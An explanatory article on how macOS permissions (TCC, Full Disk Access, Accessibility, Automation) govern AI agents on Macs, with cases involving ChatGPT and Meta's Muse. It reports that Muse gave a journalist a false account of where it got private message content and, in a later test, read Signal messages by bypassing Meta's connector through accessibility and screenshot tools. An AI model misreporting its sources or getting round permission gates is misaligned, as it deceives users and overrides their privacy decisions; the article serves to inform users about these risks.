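# macOS permissions for AI agents: what they allow, how long they last and which programs can use them

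## How macOS decides what an app may do

macOS, the operating system on Apple's Mac computers, keeps some of a user's data and some of the computer's functions behind permissions. An app can read the user's messages, record the screen or press buttons in another app only if the user has approved it for that purpose. The part of macOS that makes these decisions and records the user's answers is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). It is several years older than today's AI agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on the computer for a user, and it treats an agent like any other program.

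Agents tend to need more access than other programs. A chatbot answers questions in its own window, whereas an agent may read email, manage files and operate other apps. Many agents therefore request Full Disk Access, as IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains. That permission gives an agent access to nearly all the files that TCC protects, including Mail, Messages and Safari data.

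### The kinds of agent on a Mac

Some agents, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, run in a terminal, the text window in which people type commands. Claude Code mostly runs commands and edits files. It uses the screen only when it has no more precise tool, for instance to click through a graphical app it has just built. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* lists two macOS permissions for this. Accessibility lets the agent click, type and scroll in other apps, and Screen Recording lets it capture what they show. In System Settings, the user finds both under the name of the terminal app, because TCC checks the program responsible for a command and not always the command itself.

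Other agents are desktop apps with their own windows. OpenAI's Codex app needs the same two permissions and appears in the settings under its own name, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. Anthropic's desktop app can also click, type and open other apps, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

An agent can also run as a background service, without a window. OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, can run as a LaunchAgent, a program that macOS starts for a user and keeps running in the background. A companion app handles most of the permissions. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* warns that a command may work in Terminal but fail when the Gateway runs it, because macOS attributes the request to a different program, and that macOS may block a network connection without showing a prompt. Each permission is also separate, so an agent may be able to take screenshots while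 all its clicks fail.

Claude Code and Codex also require their own approvals, which are separate from the macOS permissions and enforced by the agent's own software. In Claude Code, the user chooses which apps the agent may control, and that choice lasts until the session (one run of the agent) ends. Codex also asks for approval, but its users can allow an app permanently. macOS itself, up to version 27.2, lets an agent with the Accessibility permission operate any app.

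### Four separate checks

TCC is one of several access controls in macOS, and a request must pass every one that applies to it.

Unix file permissions are the oldest of these controls. Each file and folder has settings that determine whether its owner, a group and everyone else may read, write or execute it, and since 2005 access control lists have allowed finer rules. No higher layer overrides these settings, so an app with Full Disk Access still cannot open a file that they bar the user from opening, according to *Permissions, privacy and TCC* from The Eclectic Light Company, a technical blog about macOS. But Unix permissions distinguish only between users, not between apps, so any app runs with the full privileges of the person who opens it. People want their mail program to reach all their email, but under Unix permissions alone a photo editor could reach it too, as the same blog's *Why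 all this privacy protection?* explains.

System Integrity Protection (SIP), which Apple introduced in 2015 with OS X El Capitan, protects system files from changes. It applies to every process, including those that run with administrator rights or as root, the Unix account that otherwise has unlimited privileges.

The App Sandbox confines a single app. A sandboxed app has its own folder and can reach the rest of the user's home folder only through entitlements, which are capabilities that the developer declares in the app's code signature and users cannot change. The signature is cryptographic data that identifies the developer and shows whether anyone has altered the code. Apple requires the sandbox for every app in its App Store, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, SIP and TCC* points out, but apps from elsewhere don't have to use it.

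TCC limits which programs can access private data, use devices such as the camera, or control other apps. It applies to every app and command-line tool, wherever it came from.

An agent from outside the App Store may therefore be restricted only by Unix permissions, SIP and TCC. SIP mostly protects Apple's own system files. Unix permissions stop the agent from reading another user's documents but do little to keep it from reading those of the person who started it. That leaves TCC as the main barrier between such an agent and its user's mail, messages and screen.

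Besides the App Sandbox, macOS has a platform sandbox policy that covers all processes, whether or not they use the App Sandbox. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) shows how this policy backs up TCC. Apple's standard camera software checks with TCC before it provides any images, but a developer could bypass that software and address the camera hardware directly. The platform policy detects the attempt and triggers the same permission prompt. It protects files in a similar way, sorting them into about 130 classes (as of macOS 15.1) by the app or kind of data they belong to.

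### The extension of 2018

TCC took its current form in 2018, in macOS 10.14 Mojave. Until then, Apple's sandboxing had restricted only apps from the App Store, according to TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges*. Mojave required all apps to get approval to use the camera and microphone, to read more kinds of private data than before, and to send Apple events, the messages one app uses to control another. It also required Full Disk Access for the data of Mail, Messages and Safari. macOS 10.15 added consent for the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

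Before Mojave's release, TidBITS thought Apple had little choice but expected that people who saw too many prompts would click OK without reading them and eventually approve a request from malware. The developer Dave Nanian compared the many alerts to those Microsoft had added to Windows Vista and later removed. Agents don't ease this problem, since a new user may see several requests within minutes of installing one.

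### One request, step by step

The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?* (2026) used the system log of a Mac mini running macOS 26.4 to trace a request from Insent, a small test app that runs outside the App Sandbox and has no entitlements. Insent tried to list the user's Documents folder and open a text file from it, roughly as a file-searching agent would.

1. The system intercepts the attempt. Its sandbox service, sandboxd, sends a request to tccd, the background process that runs TCC.
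2. tccd works out which program is responsible, in this case Insent itself, and looks for a grant of Full Disk Access. (A grant is a stored decision that a named program may use one protected resource.) If there is one, the listing goes ahead.
3. If there is none, the outcome depends on the narrower permission for the Documents folder. tccd looks for a stored decision on that and runs a series of checks on Insent's code.
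4. A stored yes lets the request through, and a stored no stops it. If the user has never decided, a dialog appears, and macOS stores the answer for next time.

The user sees a prompt only when no decision is on record. When a decision already existed, sandboxd received it in just under 0.06 seconds, whether it was an approval or a refusal, and the user saw nothing. If the recorded decision is a refusal, the agent receives only an error.

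Turning off an app's Full Disk Access doesn't by itself block the app from Documents, because tccd then checks the narrower Documents permission. Turning that off as well blocks the app from the folder. When Full Disk Access is on, it overrides the Documents setting, so Insent could read Documents even with its Documents switch off. A user who refuses an agent the Documents folder and later gives it Full Disk Access for some other reason therefore reverses the refusal.

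These folder checks apply mainly to reading. In tests for The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026), Insent could save files into protected folders without TCC's approval, subject only to Unix permissions. According to the blog's general explainer, saving needs consent too, but the tests are better evidence, at least for macOS 26.4. Network and removable volumes seem to be exceptions, with some protection against writing as well.

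### Prompts and settings

Users can grant access to many resources with a single click in a dialog. These include the camera, the microphone, contacts and the Documents folder. Automation, the permission for one app to send commands to another specific app through Apple events, is granted the same way. Developers often have to supply the sentence that explains the request in the dialog, and for some resources the app needs an entitlement before it can request access.

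Full Disk Access has no such dialog. Fileside (2024), the developer of a file manager, contrasts it with the Documents prompt, which appears as soon as an app needs access. When an app without Full Disk Access tries to read a file that requires it, macOS blocks the attempt and adds the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off (IBTimes UK, *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, November 2026). The user then has to open System Settings and turn the switch on. Developers can usually only direct users to the right page.

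The Accessibility permission falls somewhere between the two. An alert appears, but it only lets the user deny the request or open System Settings to turn the permission on, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Screen Recording also starts with a request from the app. If the user refuses, macOS does not show the prompt again and the user can grant the permission only in the settings, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Even after the user approves, the agent may need a restart before it can capture anything.

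According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, users can add an app by hand to the lists for Full Disk Access, Accessibility, Screen Recording and Input Monitoring (the permission to receive keyboard, mouse and trackpad input meant for other apps). The lists for the camera, the microphone, Automation and Files & Folders have no button for this, so an app appears there only after it requests access. The four permissions that users can grant by hand include the ones with the widest reach, and an installation guide can walk someone through all four before the agent tries anything that needs them.

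A person is supposed to make the decision in each of these cases. OpenAI says that Codex cannot approve security and privacy prompts on the computer it is operating.

### Access by intent

When a user chooses a file in an Open dialog, macOS treats the choice as permission and does not ask for consent. A separate system process runs the dialog, which Apple calls the Open and Save Panel, so the app does not see the list of files while the user browses. Dragging a file onto an app, double-clicking it or choosing it from the Open Recent menu also counts as permission.

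System Settings does not show access that a user grants by choosing a folder in an Open dialog. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security* (2026) found that the app Insent could go on reading the Documents folder after the user had picked it in this way, even though System Settings showed Insent's access to that folder as off. The blog's *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026), published ten days later, proposes an explanation. When a user selects a folder, macOS attaches a hidden marker to it, and the sandbox in the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that marker. The sandbox does not report the decision to TCC, so TCC's settings page cannot show it. Apple has documented very little of this, so the details are partly inference, but the behaviour was easy to reproduce for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It did not seem to extend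 to iCloud Drive.

Selecting a project folder in a desktop agent's Open dialog gives the agent access to that folder, but Files & Folders may not list this access, or may even show its switch turned off. Restarting the Mac is probably the best way to end such access, though according to the blog, this may not always work.

### Names that changed

Apple has renamed the permission to control other apps twice within a few months. The newest names appear in macOS 27.3, which was still in its third developer beta on 1 December 2026, according to appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da*.

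| macOS version | Name in System Settings | Meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 | Accessibility | Any app that controls the Mac or other apps |
| 27.0 to 27.2 | Device Control and Data Access | The same apps, under a name that also mentions data |
| 27.3 betas, from beta 2 | Accessibility | Assistive technology, such as screen readers |
| 27.3 betas, from beta 2 | System & App Protection Override | Other apps that control apps or automate tasks |

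Apple made the split with agents in mind. It had warned that increasingly capable and autonomous agents would make broad permissions riskier, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026).

macOS 27 did not merge the long-standing permissions for recording the screen and monitoring the keyboard into the new Device Control and Data Access setting, though the setting's name and Apple's description of it could suggest otherwise. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces that description, according to which an app with this access can operate every other app, capture the screen, follow what the user types, read and send email, change contacts and photos, and keep track of websites.

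The evidence shows only that Device Control replaced Accessibility. The new prompts appeared in the fifth beta of macOS 27 in August 2026 and surprised administrators in a forum thread started by dmccluskey (2026), *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*. After the general release in September, one of them wrote that Accessibility was "no longer present" and needed configuring under the new name. Nobody in the thread reported the loss of Screen Recording or Input Monitoring. Apple's list of privacy settings has separate entries for both, but it also still lists Accessibility, so it may be out of date.

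The new name more likely spelled out what the old permission already allowed. Apple's user guide warns that anyone who lets an app control the Mac through accessibility features also gives it access to their contacts, calendar and other information. An app that can operate Mail's window can read whatever the window displays, even without permission to access Mail's files.

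## Full Disk Access: reading and changing protected files

An agent needs Full Disk Access to read Mail's files without going through Mail's window. According to Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*, the permission gives access to the data of Mail, Messages, Safari, Home (the app for lights, locks and other household devices) and other apps, as well as Time Machine backups and certain administrative settings for all users of the Mac.

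Time Machine, the backup system built into macOS, keeps earlier versions of files, so a backup may still contain documents and messages that the user deleted long ago. The administrative settings apply to everyone with an account on the Mac, so one person's decision about an agent can affect the others.

Desktop agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. Apple calls this level of access "extraordinary" and promised in October 2026 to add more controls to it.

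### Writing and deleting

Full Disk Access has no read-only version. Apple describes it as "access", and System Settings has one switch for each app. According to the blog The Eclectic Light Company, the permission covers saving as well as reading. The blog's test app could save into protected folders even without being granted access, so for a folder like Documents, the permission may matter more for reading than for saving.

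Neither Apple's definition nor the blog's explainer mentions deletion, but the way macOS controls file access implies that Full Disk Access allows it. Once an app has Full Disk Access, TCC no longer blocks it from the user's files, and Unix permissions determine what it can do with them. Those permissions normally let people change and delete their own files, and an agent runs with the privileges of the person who started it. Users should therefore assume that an agent given Full Disk Access to summarise old email can also alter or delete their mail and message archives.

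Full Disk Access lets an agent change an app's files but not operate the app. For example, editing the Messages database would not send a message. To send one, the agent needs other permissions that let it control Messages. Apple also lists a separate permission, App Management, for updating or deleting other apps.

### What Full Disk Access does not override

Full Disk Access removes only TCC's restrictions. Unix permissions and access control lists still apply, and macOS sets access control lists by default on some common folders, including the home folder. So on a shared Mac, an agent that one person has approved normally can't open another person's private documents.

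Full Disk Access also doesn't override System Integrity Protection, which protects system files and some hidden file attributes. The only way to bypass this protection is to turn it off, which makes the whole Mac less secure.

Full Disk Access does not decrypt files. An agent may be able to copy a password manager's vault, but it cannot read the vault without its password. FileVault, which encrypts the startup disk, does not stop an agent, because the disk is already unlocked while the user is logged in.

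### Files & Folders

Files & Folders is narrower than Full Disk Access because it grants access to one location at a time. According to The Eclectic Light Company, TCC in macOS 26 protects the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, third-party cloud storage, removable and network volumes, and Time Machine backups. An agent that sorts downloaded invoices can get access to only the Downloads folder.

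The table shows what an agent outside the App Sandbox can reach with no grant, with approval for the Documents folder alone, and with Full Disk Access.

| What the agent tries to do | No grant | Documents folder allowed | Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Documents folder | Only if the user agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Read Mail, Messages or Safari data | No | No | Yes |
| Read Time Machine backups | No | No | Yes |
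| Read settings files elsewhere in the home folder | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Read files that Unix permissions close to the user | No | No | No |
| Change system files that SIP protects | No | No | No |

Apple lists separate settings for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos, but none that grants access only to the user's email or message history. An agent therefore needs Full Disk Access to read those files directly.

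Users also grant Full Disk Access for reasons that have little to do with what an app needs. Recent versions of macOS prompt the user before an app reads other apps' data, and the prompt can keep coming back. In *Adobe InDesign 2026” wants to access data from other apps*, Attinger (2026) asked on Adobe's forum how to get rid of it. The accepted answer was to turn on Full Disk Access for InDesign, a page-layout program.

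BZG Apps' *Fixing "Would Like to Access Data" Pop-Up in Unite on macOS 15* contains the same advice for Unite, which turns websites into Mac apps. The prompt appears because these apps use a shared group container, a folder that several related programs can use. BZG Apps tells customers that granting Full Disk Access won't affect the safety or privacy of their files. That may be true of what the apps do, but the permission lets a web app read every email on the Mac, when the prompt was about only one shared folder.

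The Eclectic Light Company calls Full Disk Access the simplest first step when an app has trouble with particular folders, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need and recommends checking the list of apps that have it from time to time. The list is also worth checking before installing an agent, particularly for terminals, because an agent that runs in a listed terminal can use the terminal's access without another prompt.

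### What an agent can read without a grant

TCC protects particular locations and kinds of data. Other access controls govern the rest of the home folder, which an agent outside the App Sandbox can usually read without a prompt. When macOS Mojave introduced this division, the developer Daniel Jalkut described how Terminal could still list the home folder but could no longer list the folder where Mail keeps its files, unless the user gave Terminal Full Disk Access.

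Protection often depends on a file's location rather than how private it is. Apple warns that if users move their photo library out of its usual place, macOS no longer protects it from other apps. An archive of old email exported to an ordinary folder is also unprotected, as is a folder of client work at the top level of the home folder.

Developers have more to lose than most people because macOS doesn't seem to protect some of the files that hold their credentials. Many programming tools keep their settings in hidden files in the home folder, and some of those files contain passwords or access tokens for online services. SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories, are usually in a hidden folder there too. The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected folders doesn't include any of these places. The list isn't exhaustive, but a developer can also install a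 new terminal app and connect to a server with an SSH key without macOS asking for access to the key file.

Unix permissions normally stop other users from reading these keys, but the agent runs as the key's owner, so it can read them. If a key has a passphrase, an agent that copies the file still can't use the key without it. Refusing Full Disk Access doesn't protect the keys, so a developer who has turned down every request from an agent may still have left it the credentials to a company's servers. Those credentials can be more valuable to an attacker than years of email.

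### The ChatGPT complaint of July 2026

In July 2026 a Reddit user accused ChatGPT's Mac app of bypassing macOS security, according to *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* (Sohail, 2026). After an update disrupted their chat layout and project history, the user asked ChatGPT where the missing projects were, and it replied with the exact path of a folder on the Mac. The user concluded that the app was indexing local files, including hidden ones, even though it did not have Full Disk Access.

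The app probably did not bypass anything. Another Reddit user pointed out that any Mac app can find the user's home folder unless something like a sandbox confines it, and that macOS requires special permission only for certain places, such as Documents. Another commenter explained that ChatGPT had suddenly begun to do this because OpenAI had replaced the old chat app with one that runs commands on the computer, so ChatGPT could now list files much as a person would in Terminal. It doesn't need an index because it can produce the list when the user asks.

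Sohail quotes no statement from OpenAI, so the account of what happened on that Mac comes from the commenters, but their explanation fits the way TCC works. A list of Mail's files, or of the files in a Documents folder the user had denied the app access to, would have been stronger evidence of a bypass, but Sohail reports neither.

The user's alarm was still understandable, because macOS allows an app of this kind to see much more than the files in its workspace. The workspace is a restriction in OpenAI's own software. OpenAI tells users that the app can read and edit files there and may ask for more access when it needs it, so they could easily assume that the workspace is the limit of what the app can see.

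### Finding one conversation in Messages

Suppose a user asks an agent running in a terminal to find the conversation in which a friend recommended a dentist. Messages keeps its history in a database on the Mac, and the agent could search it with the command-line tool macos-messages.

At first the tool shows an error because it cannot read the database. Its developers advise users to check that their terminal is listed and switched on under Full Disk Access, and that they have restarted it since. The user therefore grants access to the terminal, not to the tool or the agent. Once the terminal has access, the tool can open the database. It also matches phone numbers to names in the user's contacts unless the user turns that feature off.

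The task needs perhaps a dozen messages from one friend, but Full Disk Access exposes every conversation in the database, including those with relatives, colleagues and doctors, and any login codes that have arrived by text message. It also exposes the user's email, Safari data and backups, which the task doesn't need. TCC cannot limit the program to the friend's messages, because it controls access to the database as a whole, not to individual conversations.

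Even if an agent returns only the conversation the user asked for, it may have to search all of the user's messages to find it, and a search for a word such as "dentist" may turn up messages from several other people. The agent's model usually runs on a company's servers, in which case any text the agent passes to the model leaves the Mac.

Other people wrote much of the text in Messages, and nobody asked them whether an agent could read it. A user who needs only one conversation can search in Messages and copy the relevant lines into the agent's window instead of granting Full Disk Access.

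### OpenAI's Messages plugin

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that makes this more convenient by connecting ChatGPT on the Mac to Apple Messages. It can search old conversations, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the plugin uses existing macOS features rather than a new connection built by Apple for the purpose.

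The plugin therefore needs several permissions. Sataua lists Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling apps. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT отримав доступ до приватних чатів на Mac*, a Ukrainian news report, also lists access to contacts and calls the AppleScript permission Automation. Full Disk Access lets ChatGPT read the message history, while Accessibility and Automation let it operate Messages. OpenAI advises against permanently allowing ChatGPT to send messages, because users then lose their last chance to check a message before it goes out.

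According to OpenAI, the plugin runs on the Mac, doesn't index the user's messages, and reads them only when a request calls for it. ChatGPT's desktop app stores its conversations on the Mac by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, any messages quoted in it go there too. They may remain there until the user deletes the conversation, and they may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

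These limits are meaningful, but OpenAI's software enforces them, not macOS. Once the user has turned on Full Disk Access, macOS would let ChatGPT read the user's entire message history and email at any time. ChatGPT's models also run on OpenAI's servers, so a conversation that the user wants summarised presumably has to be sent there, even if the record of the chat stays on the Mac as promised.

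Security specialists disagreed about how serious this is. Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware because the other people in a conversation never learn that a third party can read it. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout called that comparison "a little too strong", since spyware works without permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still saw a significant risk. End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit, but the message is readable on the recipient's Mac, where ChatGPT reads it.

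Richardson is right about the owner of the Mac, who has to approve several separate permissions, but his distinction gives little protection to the other people in the conversation. Someone they wrote to could always have shared a screenshot of one exchange, but the plugin can search years of messages.

### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Gruber (2026) explains in *I’ll Wait* that Meta offers the Mac version on the web rather than through the Mac App Store because Apple either doesn't permit apps that control the Mac in this way or requires entitlements that are hard to get. Within weeks of the launch, a journalist accused Muse of reading his messages without permission.

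Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., had installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he uses to test agents. On 19 September, Muse sent him a notification with an idea for a column, drawn from a private conversation in Messages about the new iPhones. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. "I never gave it permission to read my messages," Aten wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, and he remembered explicitly choosing not to.

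When Aten asked Muse how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen the text of notifications on his Mac and had no access to his message history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. Aten investigated and found that the Messages sync feature was active and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

Meta answered that Muse cannot read Messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs first said this on Threads, according to El Comercio's *Nueva acusación contra Muse*, and the Meta spokesman Andy Stone repeated it publicly on 30 September. Singleton also conceded that Muse's explanation to Aten of where its information came from was false. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the list, according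 to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's defence in *Muse privacy and trust* by adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside the App Sandbox. Without Full Disk Access, the app could not read the Messages database. He then tried to reach the database indirectly by having the app control Terminal, which can have its own Full Disk Access. This triggered a prompt for permission to control Terminal, and Reece thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

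The public evidence shows that Muse obtained the content of private messages, and Meta admits that Muse's explanation was wrong. The row number suggests that Muse read the messages from the database, since on-screen notifications don't include row numbers. It doesn't show how much Muse copied. Aten wasn't sure how many messages the number represented, though some reports took it to mean that Muse had uploaded more than 187,000 rows. Databases of this kind usually number their rows in order, so it could also be the row number of the newest message Muse had processed, regardless of where Muse started.

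How Muse got into the database remains unknown. Reece's test makes it unlikely that Muse read the database directly without Full Disk Access, which supports Meta's view that someone had turned the permission on. Aten may have granted it and forgotten, or misunderstood a screen during installation. But he observed that Muse was missing from the list, which counts against that explanation. It also counts against the idea that Muse tried to read the database and macOS refused, because macOS normally adds an app to the list after such an attempt. An older approval for another program could explain the access, since macOS doesn't ask again once a user has allowed one app to control another, and Aten used this Mac to test agents. However, nobody has published evidence of such an approval, and a flaw in Muse or macOS remains possible. Meta's claim that even a software bug could not get past the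 permission is too confident, because Apple has had to fix flaws in TCC before.

Of Meta's two steps, the connector is the weaker safeguard because it is a setting in Meta's own software, while macOS enforces Full Disk Access. If Full Disk Access was on, only Meta's code prevented Muse from accessing the messages.

Later tests showed that Muse doesn't always need either step to read private messages in another app. In November 2026, Reuters, working with staff of the encrypted messaging service Signal and the research organisation AI Now Institute, asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Apple laptop. Muse bypassed Meta's connector system and read them with the Mac's accessibility and screenshot tools, The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports. The same requests failed on an iPhone, where every app runs in a sandbox. Meta replied that Muse can use other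 apps only through permissions people explicitly grant.

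## Accessibility and Automation: operating other apps

Muse read the messages from Signal's window, so it needed no access to Signal's files. One of the permissions that let it do this is Accessibility, which allows a program to read and operate another app's interface. Apple designed the underlying features for people who cannot use a screen, mouse or keyboard in the usual way. A screen reader has to find the text in any window and speak it, and voice control software has to press whichever button the user names. Both have to work even with apps whose developers didn't plan for them.

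An agent has much the same needs, because a language model works mainly with text. macOS can already describe a window as text for a screen reader. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* (2026) credits Apple's Accessibility team with the technology that lets Codex control Mac apps. OpenAI acquired much of the software, along with the team that built it, from the makers of Sky, an earlier Mac agent that read windows in the same way.

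### The accessibility tree

A Mac app describes its interface to assistive software as a tree of elements. The app is at the top, its windows are one level down, and the windows contain toolbars, lists, buttons and text fields. Each element has a role, such as "button", and usually a label. Many also have a value, such as the text in a field, and a list of actions they support. Apps built with Apple's standard controls provide most of this description automatically.

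To start an album in Apple's Music app, an agent could use the tree as follows.

1. The agent's software requests the tree for the Music window. If the agent has the Accessibility permission, macOS returns the elements and the software passes them to the model as text.
2. The model looks through the text for the element it needs, in this case a button labelled "Play", and tells the software to press it.
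3. The software sends the press to that element, and Music responds as if the user had clicked the button. If the element were a search field, the software could put text into it instead.
4. The software reads the tree again. If the button's label has changed to "Pause", the model can conclude that the music is playing.

The accessibility tree can be hard to work with. According to MacStories, it returns a lot of text about every element in a window, in inconsistent formats, and the element an agent needs may be 20 levels down. An app may also leave a button unlabelled, so the model has to guess what the button does.

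The advantage is that the agent can press a particular element even if the window has moved or another window covers it. Codex can work in several apps at once without bringing them to the front. In the MacStories test, it scrolled and clicked through Slack, a social media app and a news reader while the reviewer answered email, then wrote a report on what it had found in all three.

An agent that works in the background is convenient, but its actions are easier to miss. Someone writing in one window may not see an agent open a private conversation in another. Beta 2 of macOS 27.3 added an indicator that appears when one app controls another through System & App Protection Override.

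### Synthetic input and screenshots

When an agent can't operate a control through the accessibility tree, it can imitate the mouse and keyboard. Its software creates synthetic events (clicks, movements and keystrokes that no physical device produced), and macOS delivers them to apps much as it delivers real ones.

These events are less precise because a synthetic click usually goes to a point on the screen, and keystrokes usually go to whichever text field is active. If a window moves or a new one opens at the wrong moment, the agent may click the wrong button or type a private note into a chat. OpenAI tells users to cancel a task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window.

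OpenWork, another Mac agent, can use an app's accessible controls or work with the mouse and keyboard in the foreground, according to its documentation, *Work in desktop apps*. According to OpenClaw, macOS also distinguishes between these methods by keeping separate records for Accessibility and for posting events.

An agent also needs screenshots when the accessibility tree lacks information it needs. A game or drawing program may draw its own graphics, and the tree may then contain a single large element where the user sees dozens of objects. An agent checking whether a developer's new button overlaps some text also needs to see the result. Taking screenshots requires the Screen Recording permission.

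Some agents work mainly from screenshots. In the procedure that OpenAI describes for developers, the model receives a task and returns one or more actions, such as a click or some typing. The developer's software carries them out in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns the next actions. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Only the developer's software clicks and captures the screen, so the permissions belong to it rather than to the model.

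A MacStories reviewer found Codex more precise than agents that rely on screenshots and simulated clicks, although Codex can fall back on both. The reviewer tested it soon after the feature came out, and the models have changed since. The reason for the difference still holds. A label in the accessibility tree identifies a button directly, whereas a model working from a screenshot has to recognise the button and estimate its position.

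### How control gives access to data

An agent can't operate an app without reading at least some of what it displays. An agent with the Accessibility permission but not Full Disk Access can open Mail, search for a name, select a message and read the text from the window. TCC still blocks the agent from Mail's files, but Mail can read them and displays their contents.

OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* suggests asking Codex to look through Messages for trip ideas that a friend sent that week, add the best ones to a new note and draft a reply. Codex does this through the apps' windows, so it doesn't need access to the Messages database.

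Reading an app's window is slower than reading its database. The agent can read only what the app has loaded, so it may have to scroll through a long conversation or open messages one at a time. Full Disk Access is much more powerful for searching ten years of email.

In other cases an agent can read more in an app's window than in its files. An email program may display messages that are stored only on a server. A password manager's vault is unreadable on disk without its password, but the app can display the passwords inside once the user has unlocked it. Encryption gives little protection against an agent that can read the decrypted text in a window, which is why the Signal test worked. OpenAI's advice to keep sensitive apps closed unless a task requires them makes sense for this reason, although an agent with this permission may be able to reopen them.

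The permission also makes denying other permissions less effective. If a user denies an agent access to Contacts, the agent can't request the data directly, but it can still open the Contacts app and read the names there. This is why Apple warns about contacts and calendars.

Apple's older description of Accessibility in the settings guide, as allowing apps "to run scripts and system commands to control your Mac", doesn't mention reading. The macOS 27 wording quoted by Hackett is more explicit. Most of the actions it lists follow from one of them, controlling any app on the Mac. An agent with that control can send email through Mail, edit contacts and photos in their own apps, and read the address of each page from the browser's window. Recording the screen and monitoring the keyboard are exceptions, because macOS also has dedicated permissions for capturing pixels and keystrokes. Without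 those permissions, an agent with Accessibility can still read much of the text on the screen and see what the user has typed into an ordinary text field.

ChatGPT's Computer History, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, shows how much an app can collect this way. It builds a timeline of the user's activity that ChatGPT can refer to later. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* (2026) explains that the feature combines a record of the user's interactions with text and other context from macOS accessibility features. It takes no screenshots, and according to IT Brief Australia it doesn't need the Screen Recording permission. A user who checks only the Screen Recording list for apps that can follow their work would miss it.

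Computer History is off by default, and users choose which apps and websites it covers. OpenAI processes the event files on its servers to build the summaries but says it doesn't keep the files there. The app deletes them from the Mac after 48 hours. The summaries remain as unencrypted text files until the user deletes them, and OpenAI warns that other programs running under the same account may be able to read them. Information from an app whose files TCC protects can therefore end up in a file that is easier for other programs to read. Ed Gaile of the software company Appfire advised people to leave the feature off on a work Mac.

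### Automation and Apple events

Automation lets one program control another through commands instead of buttons and windows. An app that supports it publishes a list of the commands it accepts and the data it can return. Other programs send these commands and data requests as Apple events, often using AppleScript. Mail, for example, can return a message's subject or create a new message. Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* describes this as one app using another's features without the user opening the other app.

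The user approves each pair of apps separately. Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* gives the example of an app that uses Reminders to create a reminder about a calendar event. That app would need separate approval to control Mail. The Accessibility permission, by contrast, covers every app at once, although the macOS 27.3 betas let users restrict many agents to chosen apps.

Automation still gives an agent broad control of the approved app and, as with Accessibility, access to its data. An agent outside the App Sandbox that is approved to control Mail can use Mail's commands to read, delete or send messages. TCC does not let the user allow some of those commands and block others.

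Automation permission is riskier for some pairs of apps than for others. Terminal accepts commands to run, so an agent that controls it may be able to use whatever access Terminal has. macOS asks the user before allowing that control, as Reece's test showed. System Events, a background app that comes with macOS, can operate other apps' menus and buttons for a script. The program that sends the script needs both Accessibility permission and Automation permission for System Events.

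Automation works only if the other app's developer has provided the right command. MacStories described a band without naming it and asked Codex and Personal Computer, an agent from the AI company Perplexity, to play its latest album. Both agents identified the band by searching the web, but Personal Computer couldn't start the album through its AppleScript connection to Music. Codex opened the album in the Music window and pressed Play.

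Agents often combine Accessibility and Automation, as ChatGPT's Messages plugin does. Turning off Automation for Messages may therefore not stop ChatGPT from operating the app, because the Accessibility permission covers it too. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's New Apple Messages Feature On Mac Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the plugin works only in ChatGPT Work and Codex sessions, not in standard ChatGPT conversations.

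### Protecting the consent dialogs

Apple says that accessibility and automation features require the user's permission partly to keep them from circumventing other protections. An agent that could press any button, including Allow, could get around those protections by approving its own requests for more access.

macOS therefore treats its consent dialogs differently from ordinary windows. A system process displays them, so the app that made the request doesn't control the dialog. macOS can also distinguish input from a physical mouse or keyboard from events that a program created, which allows a protected dialog to ignore synthetic clicks. For permissions that the user turns on in System Settings, macOS may require a password or Touch ID as well.

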